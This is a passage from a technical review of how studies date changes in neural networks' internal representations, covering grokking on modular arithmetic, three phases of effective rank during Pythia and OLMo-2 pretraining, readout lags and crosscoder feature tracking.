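The rank approached its final value a median of 17,000 steps after onset on multiplication and 18,000 on addition. The lag stayed above 10,000 steps when Truong varied the analysis settings. However, the definition can only produce a lag, because it dates compression to the first step after onset at which the rank has completed 90% of its remaining fall. It would still date compression after onset even if most of it had happened before.

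The share of the rank's total fall that has happened by onset is more informative. In a separate comparison with ordinary weight decay, this share was 0.66 for the MLP and 0.87 for a transformer without normalisation. Adding only LayerNorm to the transformer lowered it to 0.25. If the rank started at 100 and ended at 20, it would be about 30 at onset without LayerNorm and 80 with it. The comparison used few seeds, so the direction of this effect is more certain than its size.

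Architecture can therefore affect when a rank measure changes as much as it affects how a norm behaves. Adding LayerNorm also reversed the correlation between weight norm and effective rank after onset, from 0.70 to −0.80. In a larger set of transformer runs without normalisation, the rank at onset was typically only 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value.

LayerNorm may allow embeddings to compress later by making the network insensitive to their size. To test this, Truong set criteria in advance, then added a simpler normalisation that removed only the scale of each embedding. At onset, the fraction of compression completed was 0.90, about the same as without any normalisation. This rules out input scale alone as the cause, but leaves the effect of LayerNorm unexplained.

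The rank may still change after it levels off. In some MLPs with weak weight decay, it levelled off at about 22 and much later fell to about 4, while the weight norm roughly doubled. Mehendale and Chopra traced a similar combination of rising norm and falling rank to AdamW's $\epsilon$. The optimiser might therefore also explain some of the late compression in Truong's networks. Researchers could test this by repeating the runs with different values of $\epsilon$.

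The audit also shows why a few settings are not enough to establish a pattern. In the first set of norm settings for addition, the time of compression correlated with the norm at 0.95. When Truong extended the set to nine settings, the correlation fell to 0.29.

### Leads and lags

Other studies place the change in a network's representations before onset or at about the same time. *ILDR*, by Golwala, uses the average squared distance between the centres of different classes, divided by the average squared distance of examples from their own class centre. A high ratio means that the classes form tight, well-separated groups. Golwala computes the ratio from held-out examples, so it needs their labels.

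*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) measures circuit synchronisation, the extent to which hidden units share the same strongest frequency. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) looks for loops among the embeddings of the numbers. It connects embeddings within a certain distance of each other and increases that distance step by step. A loop that lasts over a wide range of distances is unlikely to be noise. In the paper's transformer, the longest-lasting loop lasted over a range of about 0.08 units before grokking and 0.20–0.25 afterwards.

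*Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) also reports a sharp rise in loop persistence, but places it at the transition. In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) found that the intrinsic dimension of the last layer dropped suddenly as validation accuracy jumped.

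In the table, positive numbers mean that the measure changed before onset and negative numbers mean that it changed afterwards.

| Measure | Study | Computed from | Accuracy threshold | Event timed | Lead or lag in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-distance ratio | *ILDR* | activations before the output layer | 95% | rises above 2.5 times its baseline | +950 |
| Weight norm | *ILDR* | all parameters | 95% | falls below 75% of its baseline | −450 |
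| Running average of the gradient | *ILDR* | gradients | 95% | falls below 50% of its baseline | −1,862, varying widely |
| Synchronisation, task's own order | Sivasankar | first MLP block | 95% | stays above 0.5 for 500 steps | +405 to +1,960 |
| Synchronisation, ordinary number order | Sivasankar | same activations | 95% | stays above 0.5 for 500 steps | −1,327 to −2,311 |
| Topology, transformer | Tang and colleagues | embeddings and hidden layers | none | changes align best with changes in accuracy | about −1,000 |
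| Topology, MLP | Tang and colleagues | embeddings and hidden layers | none | changes align best with changes in accuracy | about 0 |
| Intrinsic dimension | Brown and colleagues | last-layer activations | none | sudden drop | about 0 |
| Effective rank, MLP | Truong | embedding matrix | 90% | completes 90% of its fall after onset | −17,000 to −18,000 |
| Effective rank, transformer | Truong | embedding matrix | 90% | completes 90% of its fall after onset | about −27,000 |

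### Why the timings disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers time different parts of a curve. Suppose an effective rank starts to fall 2,000 steps before onset, falls fastest at onset and levels off 20,000 steps later. The rank leads the transition, coincides with it or lags far behind it, depending on which point a researcher chooses. In the crystallisation study, the later fall in rank began before onset but was steepest after it.

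This could explain why *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) reports that dimensionality collapsed before generalisation on every task and architecture it tested, while Truong reports long lags. The transformer without LayerNorm had completed 87% of its compression by onset, but its rank still took many thousands of steps to settle. Intrinsic dimension, the measure Brown and colleagues used, also gives more than one possible date for the transition. According to Truong, it rose briefly at the start of generalisation in the group's slower runs, then fell to a new low.

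Gradual changes are especially hard to date. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) fitted a new final linear layer, or readout, to the network's activations at each checkpoint to see how much of the answer the representation already supported. On algorithmic tasks, the representation improved gradually before onset, while the network's own readout still favoured the training examples. If the change is this gradual, the threshold used to date it largely determines how far it appears to precede onset.

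The choice of coordinates can determine whether a measure signals a transition before or after its onset. Sivasankar studied multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113, with 20 networks for each. Listing the answers as successive powers of a suitable number turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 give the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Since 3 is the first power and 2 is the second, the network can multiply them by adding 1 and 2 to reach the third power, 6. Synchronisation appeared before onset on average when the answers were in this order, but the same measure applied to the same activations crossed its threshold after onset when they were in numerical order.

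Part of this difference came from using one threshold for both orders, because even untrained networks scored higher in the task's own order. When Sivasankar required an equal rise above the untrained level, the score in the task's own order still reached it first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each modulus. Basis-agnostic measures such as effective rank don't require choosing an order.

The result also depends on which layer is measured. In Tang and colleagues' MLPs for moduli 113 and 149, the total persistence of all loops generally rose in the embedding but fell in the third hidden layer. Truong describes work by AlQuabeh and colleagues in which the effective rank of the embedding stayed largely stable while that of the first layer fell.

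The size of the lead Golwala reports depends heavily on the accuracy threshold, because much of the lead came while test accuracy was already rising. In five runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%. With an onset threshold of 30%, the lead in the four runs above 30% would have been at most 200 steps, compared with 200 to 1,200 steps under the 95% threshold.

The rules for smoothing and baselines can also change the result. For modulus 113, Sivasankar's average lead was 890 steps when a single crossing of the threshold counted and 405 when the measure had to stay above it for 500 steps. In Truong's addition runs, requiring 80% of the remaining fall instead of 95% shortened the lag from 24,750 to 11,500 steps. Tang and colleagues saved checkpoints every 500 steps, so their lag of about 1,000 steps is only two checkpoints long.

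Golwala compared each measure with its value at step 3,000, so the first possible alarm was at step 3,100. When the training set contained 40% of the pairs, the network grokked at step 3,000, so no measure could have given an early warning. The ratio's alarm came 500 steps after grokking. The running average of the gradient raised an alarm before onset in three of eight seeds, but all three alarms came at step 3,100, which looks more like an unstable baseline than successful detection.

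The weight norm can signal a transition before it begins. In Golwala's single run on composing permutations, its alarm came 12,600 steps before onset, compared with 14,800 for the ratio.

### Whether a lead helps to locate the transition

A measure can change before grokking in every run without being closely related to it. Across nine tasks, 179 of Sivasankar's 180 networks grokked, and all 179 memorised their training data first. On average, memorisation preceded grokking by longer than synchronisation did. Any quantity that changes while a network fits its training data will therefore appear to give early warning of grokking.

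Within tasks, the timing of synchronisation also correlated only weakly with grokking onset across runs (rank correlation 0.18). On eight of the nine tasks, the gap between synchronisation and onset varied more across seeds than onset itself did, so the average onset step for the task would have predicted onset at least as well.

In an earlier version of his paper, Sivasankar called synchronisation a causal precursor of grokking on modular addition, but he has withdrawn that claim because the supporting experiment changed weight decay rather than synchronisation. Truong's audit cites the leads of 500 to 3,000 steps reported for synchronisation in that version as evidence that different measures change at different times. The revised multiplication results still support that point, but the original figures are no longer reliable evidence for it.

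Tang and colleagues shuffled increasing shares of the training labels and checked whether the topology still changed, which is a stronger test than checking whether it changes before the transition. With up to 10% of labels shuffled, the transformer grokked and the topological measures closely followed its test accuracy. With 20% or more, it did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and the relationship largely disappeared. These results link the change in topology to generalisation, although the change came too late to give advance warning.

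The control does not show that the measure would work on other tasks. On MNIST, where the classes have no natural circular order, Tang and colleagues found no sharp topological transition. MNIST may also be unsuitable for this comparison. Chou and colleagues attribute the delayed generalisation in *Omnigrok*'s MNIST set-up to a representation that deteriorated early in training and a poorly adjusted readout, rather than to the process they found on algorithmic tasks.

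Salah and Yevick (2025) propose a measure based on dropout, which switches off random units. They repeatedly test a network with different units switched off and record how much its accuracy varies. This variance peaks during grokking. The peak can help date a completed transition, but researchers can only identify it once the variance has started to fall.

The weight norm dated the transition surprisingly well in Golwala's comparison of eight seeds on modular multiplication. Onset varied with a standard deviation of about 470 steps, while the gap between alarm and onset varied by 250 steps for the class-distance ratio and 200 for the weight norm. In Golwala's figures, the correlation with onset was 0.85 for the ratio and 0.94 for the norm. The norm therefore located the transition at least as consistently as the ratio, but only after it had happened. All eight runs used the same constant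 learning rate and weight decay, so they did not test whether the norm stays reliable when those settings change.

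## Evidence from language-model pretraining

Language-model pretraining is a harder test for these measures than grokking. The learning rate rises during warmup and then falls, the layers are normalised, and the model usually sees most of its training text only once. Weight and gradient norms therefore respond strongly to the training settings, and no single accuracy curve marks the transition. Li and colleagues compared loss and gradient norm with representation summaries, including effective rank computed from covariance eigenvalues, throughout pretraining in two open model families.

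### Three phases in the activation spectrum

The two families were Pythia, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo-2, with models of 1 and 7 billion. Their developers published checkpoints from throughout training. Li and colleagues ran each checkpoint on 15,000 sequences from FineWeb, a dataset of web text, and recorded the last layer's activations on the final token. In these models a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so only the final token's activations can reflect the whole sequence.

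In OLMo-2 7B, loss and gradient norm fell almost steadily. Effective rank went through three phases:

- During learning-rate warmup, it collapsed as variance concentrated in a few directions.
- It then grew two- to threefold, which the paper calls the entropy-seeking phase.
- Finally it fell again, in what the paper calls the compression-seeking phase.

The power-law exponent αReQ moved in the opposite direction to the rank, as expected. Pythia models went through the same sequence. Later in the OLMo-2 7B run, the rank expanded and contracted again, so three phases do not always describe the full run.

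The contrast between gradient norm and representation summaries therefore appears in large models too, but this comparison does not include the weight norm. The gradient norm also does not always fall steadily. It more than doubled late in Defazio's long run. Even a curve that only falls can bend at a transition, so the absence of a rise does not by itself show that the curve is uninformative.

The initial collapse is short, but expansion and compression take up most of training, so neither of those two is fast enough to count as a phase change. The turning points between the phases are better candidates, but they are hard to date because the checkpoints are widely spaced.

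### Links to memorisation and question answering

Li and colleagues measured how closely each Pythia model followed simple word statistics across the phases. For comparison, they used a program that predicts the next token from the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training corpus. That stretch was four tokens or fewer in 72% of cases. They correlated the probabilities that the program and the language model gave to answers from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The correlation rose during expansion, peaked near the end of that phase, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

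Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved during both expansion and compression. TriviaQA accuracy rose suddenly once the correlation with the word statistics had levelled off, so most of its improvement came during compression. Li and colleagues suggest that models first learn short-range patterns and later to combine information over longer contexts. Alternatively, the scoring may make the rise look more sudden than it is. TriviaQA answers are marked either right or wrong, so a gradual increase in the probability of the right answer may not affect accuracy until it becomes the model's most probable answer.

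Across six models, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89. The reported p-values for Pythia overstate the evidence because they treat 20 checkpoints from the same run as independent observations. Despite the negative overall correlation, accuracy and rank rose together during the expansion phase, so researchers cannot tell from a rise in rank alone whether the model is getting better or worse at the task. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

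They also removed directions from the fully trained models' activations. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, Pythia-1B's SciQ accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.225, slightly below chance for four options. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 0.849. Most of the information needed for this test was therefore in lower-variance directions, to which the participation ratio gives little weight.

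### A toy model of the phases

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues trained a much simpler model, with linear features and a linear output layer, using gradient descent on cross-entropy. It went through all three phases only when some classes were more common than others and there were fewer feature dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions. When either condition was missing, the representation expanded and levelled off.

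The toy model first separates the common classes, and its features align with its output weights. The effective rank then rises as the model becomes more confident about those classes. When the model starts to separate the rare classes, it has no spare dimensions, so it reuses existing ones, especially the strongest, and the rank falls.

The equations show why strong directions have an advantage. Let $\sigma_i$ be the size of the features along direction $i$, and let $r_i$ measure how strongly the current prediction errors push along that direction. If the features and output weights start out balanced, then

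$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt}=\eta\, r_i\,\sigma_i .$$

Larger directions therefore grow by larger amounts, but this alone does not lower the effective rank. For example, two directions of size 2 and 1 with the same $r_i$ might grow to 4 and 2, which leaves their shares of the variance unchanged. The rank falls only if the errors also make $r_i$ larger along the strongest directions.

The learning rate multiplies every term in these equations, so changing it affects how quickly the model passes through the phases but not their order. This suggests that the initial collapse does not require warmup, though warmup could affect its timing. The argument applies less directly to real language models, which take finite steps with AdamW. The theory also assumes that learning from one sequence does not change predictions on another.

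Pythia and OLMo-2 both used AdamW, so the results do not show whether another optimiser would produce the same phases. Muon might not produce them, because it equalises the singular values of its updates and could spread growth over more directions.

### Effective rank after pretraining

Li and colleagues also followed an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3.1, through three stages of further training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the response people preferred in each pair. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Effective rank rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR.

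The fall in rank during RLVR accompanied a loss of variety in the model's answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model solved more problems after 2,400 steps of RLVR than before when allowed 16 attempts at each, but fewer when allowed 256. RLVR seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, while losing some rarer solutions. But the three stages also differ in their data and training settings, so the change in objective may not explain the whole difference in rank.

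In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B from different pretraining checkpoints. Models that started from later checkpoints did better on held-out examples from the fine-tuning dataset, but on a different dataset, performance leveled off or fell as the starting checkpoint got later. The later checkpoints also had higher effective rank. Longer pretraining could have caused both the higher rank and the weaker transfer, so this does not show that rank affected transfer.

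### Changes during warmup

The initial collapse in effective rank occurs as the learning rate rises, so it could reflect the optimiser as well as learning. Other measures change at about the same time. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) measured the intrinsic dimension of Pythia's activations with TwoNN in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*. The dimension fell sharply before about step 1,000, just as scores on language and reasoning tests began to rise.

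*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) tracked the readout, the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token. The readout changed most between steps 512 and 1,600 in all three Pythia models studied. Grammatical ability improved over a similar period in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model examined in *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025). The table gives the timing of these changes in steps, converting token counts at about 2 million tokens per step.

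| Point in Pythia's training | What changes | Study |
|---|---|---|
| During warmup | effective rank collapses | Li and colleagues |
| Steps 64 to 2,000 | accuracy on subject–verb agreement rises from about 50% to over 90% | Bayazit and colleagues |
| Steps 512 to 1,600 | readout changes most | He and colleagues |
| Before about step 1,000 | intrinsic dimension falls sharply | Lee and colleagues |
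| Step 1,430 | warmup ends | He and colleagues |

All the Pythia models follow the same schedule, so their public checkpoints cannot be used to separate these changes from warmup. He et al. therefore trained four new models with 31 million parameters each. When they multiplied only the readout's learning rate by 0.25, 1 and 4, its features typically peaked at steps 128, 64 and 32, respectively. Halving the warmup from 1,430 to 715 steps left this peak at step 64.

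The warmup result is weaker than it looks. If the learning rate rises linearly, halving the warmup doubles the learning rate at every step up to step 715. It took a fourfold increase in the readout's learning rate to move the peak by one saved checkpoint, so a twofold increase could easily have had an effect too small to detect. The peaks also came long before the end of either warmup, and each setting had only one run.

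The effect of the readout's learning rate is clearer. It changed the early timeline considerably but had little effect on the final loss. After 0.27 billion tokens, the validation loss of the model with the fastest readout was 1.20 nats lower than the standard model's (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). By the end of training, all the losses were within 0.06 nats of each other.

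Lee and colleagues also made a comparison that is less affected by the schedule. They generated sentences from 12 categories of words. In one dataset they chose each word independently, which gives 12 degrees of freedom. In another they chose words in fixed groups of four, which gives three degrees of freedom. They also made a version of each dataset with the words in every sentence shuffled.

Intrinsic dimension also fell sharply on shuffled text, so the fall was not specific to meaningful sentences. But from about step 1,000, the gap in intrinsic dimension between the two datasets settled at about 25 on ordinary sentences and became small when the words were shuffled. The same checkpoint processed all the datasets, so a general expansion or contraction of its activations cannot easily explain why the gap depended on word order.

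A linear measure, the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance, did not show this change. It followed the surface variety of the text and rose when the words were shuffled. Detecting the transition therefore depended on the choice of summary and probe sets as well as on using activations.

### An abrupt change after warmup

The transition in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* is easier to separate from the learning-rate schedule. The researchers trained BERT, a model that predicts missing words, from three random seeds. The loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, after warmup had ended at step 10,000 and while the learning rate was declining smoothly.

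At the start of this drop, some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the models improved sharply on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a similar ungrammatical one. When the researchers penalised attention between related words throughout training, neither change was clearly visible and BLiMP accuracy stayed lower. This is evidence that the attention pattern, or something closely tied to it, helps the model learn grammar.

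A gradual change can look abrupt if the optimiser takes unusually long steps while it happens. For example, if the weights move ten times as far per step for a while, a plot against the step number compresses that part of the change tenfold. To check for this, the researchers replotted loss, attention structure and BLiMP accuracy against the weight norm, the distance from the initial weights, and the length of the path the weights had travelled. The transition stayed abrupt in all three cases.

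Longer steps are therefore an unlikely explanation. However, the researchers could only estimate the path length from saved checkpoints, and this estimate misses any back-and-forth movement between them. The check also doesn't rule out other effects of the optimiser, such as a change in the direction the weights move.

Both norms changed around this transition. The squared gradient norm rose sharply between the change in attention and the improvement in grammar, then declined slowly. The weight norm was already rising and began rising faster when grammar improved. Intrinsic dimension, a representation summary computed from the activations on a special token at the start of the text, fell steeply just before the change in attention, rose until grammar improved, and then declined. The gradient norm and intrinsic dimension therefore identified much the same period, and the main advantage of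 intrinsic dimension was its earlier fall. This is only one kind of transition, but it is a counterexample to the idea that norms fail to detect phase changes outside toy tasks.

The same experiments also show a limit of CKA, since models with similar representations by this measure can still behave differently. In another set of runs, the researchers suppressed the attention pattern for only the first 3,000 steps. CKA between these models and the ordinary ones eventually approached the level found between ordinary models with different seeds, but their output probabilities still differed from those of the ordinary models more than two ordinary models' probabilities differed from each other.

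A change in the weights needs a control before it can be attributed to the formation of induction heads. In small transformers with two and three layers, the distance the attention weights move between checkpoints goes from rising to falling around the time these heads form. The heads that go on to perform induction are among those that move most. But a similar turn appears in a one-layer model, which cannot form induction heads because they rely on information from a head in an earlier layer. A researcher looking only at the two-layer model could easily have mistaken the turn for a sign of induction. Later swings in the distance are larger and probably due to the learning-rate schedule. This evidence is informal, and the distance between checkpoints is only a proxy for the gradient.

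### When outputs lag behind representations

Most of the dates for new abilities come from a model's outputs, which depend on the readout as well as the representation. If $h$ is the last layer's activation vector and $w$ is the readout's row for a token, the token's score is $h\cdot w$. Between two checkpoints it changes by

$$\Delta h\cdot w+h\cdot\Delta w+\Delta h\cdot\Delta w .$$

The first term comes from the representation, the second from the readout, and the third from both changing together. Given "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B's activations at step 1,000 favoured "is" when decoded with the readout from that step and "are" when decoded with the final readout.

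He et al. measured this gap by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the activations whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was almost perfect by step 512, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Chou et al. found a similar delay between the representation and the readout on algorithmic tasks. A representation summary that changes before accuracy does may therefore correctly mark the time of a change that the outputs do not yet show.

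In Pythia-1B, the readout caught up quickly. Using the readout from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats on activations from step 256, but by only 0.15 nats on activations from step 512. The lag therefore casts more doubt on dates from early in training than on the later rise in TriviaQA accuracy.

On activations from step 1,000, replacing the model's own readout with the final one raised accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 0.800 to 0.925. When the researchers rotated the final readout to match the orientation of the model's own, accuracy fell to 0.566. The improvement therefore depended on the final readout's exact orientation. This makes it weaker evidence of a lag than the drop in loss, which persisted after the same kind of alignment.

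Outputs can also make a gradual change look sudden. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. Around epochs 230–250, the average length of correctly spelled words in its generated text began to jump from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different misspellings peaked and then collapsed. The loss curves showed no obvious transition.

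By default, the model generated text by always choosing the most probable next character. If the correct character has one close alternative, raising its probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes which character the model picks but barely affects the loss. The synchronised changes in word length and spelling could therefore partly reflect many such switches. Hong and Hong did not measure norms or activations, and they leave open whether the model's representations also changed abruptly.

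### Following individual features

Scalar summaries cannot identify which features a model gains or loses. Researchers can look for these changes with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation vector from a small number of learned directions, called features, one of which might respond to plural nouns. But autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints learn different sets of features, which are hard to match.

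A crosscoder solves this by learning one shared set of features for several checkpoints. For checkpoint $c$, it approximates the activations as

$$\hat x_c=W_c f+b_c ,$$

where $f$ lists how active each feature is and is the same for every checkpoint. Each checkpoint has its own matrix $W_c$ and offset $b_c$, so a feature can grow, shrink or change direction during training and still keep its identity.

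Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters each. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would weaken the model's preference for the grammatically correct word. They divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total over all checkpoints. The resulting shares show when a feature matters but not how much, because a feature with effects ten times larger at every checkpoint would have the same shares. The table gives some of the results for Pythia-1B.

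| Feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Features that appeared early in training mostly detected particular words or pieces of words, while later ones more often detected grammatical categories. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement hardly changed after 4 billion tokens, but the features used for it kept changing. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features shared between several languages replaced some that had worked in only one.

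He and colleagues applied a crosscoder to the readout's weights, so they did not need to collect activations. They also trained probes to recognise 35 broad categories of words, such as animals, from the readout's rows. In Pythia-160M, all 35 became recognisable by step 1,000, and recognition of 33 of them improved most between steps 128 and 1,000. Although the method uses only weights, it links the reorganisation to categories of word meaning, which neither a norm nor an effective rank could do.

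To find when the reorganisation happened, they combined six measures of how the features changed, such as growth and rotation, into one score. They then estimated how often the measures would line up by chance by shifting each one in time by a different amount and recomputing the score. The early peak was distinguishable from these shifted versions in all three Pythia models ($p=0.005$ in two and 0.04 in the third), but not in OLMo-2-7B ($p=0.12$). Studies that report several scalars changing together could use the same control.

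Feature tracking does not replace scalar measures, because researchers still have to choose which checkpoints to compare. Bayazit and colleagues chose theirs by looking for changes in accuracy and in the similarity of activations, and they acknowledge that this choice can affect the conclusions. Their descriptions of features also involve human judgement. Training a crosscoder on three checkpoints of a billion-parameter model took them about 12 hours on one high-end GPU, which is practical for a few checkpoints but slow for continuous monitoring.

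The choice of checkpoints can change the results considerably. He and colleagues classified 24% of features in the Pythia-1B readout as peaking early and then decaying, but only 0.02% when they left out the checkpoints before step 256. The timing of the reorganisation was more stable, falling in the same window for 20 of 21 Pythia crosscoders. Simpler measures of how far the readout moved, which used no crosscoder, placed the largest change just before that window.
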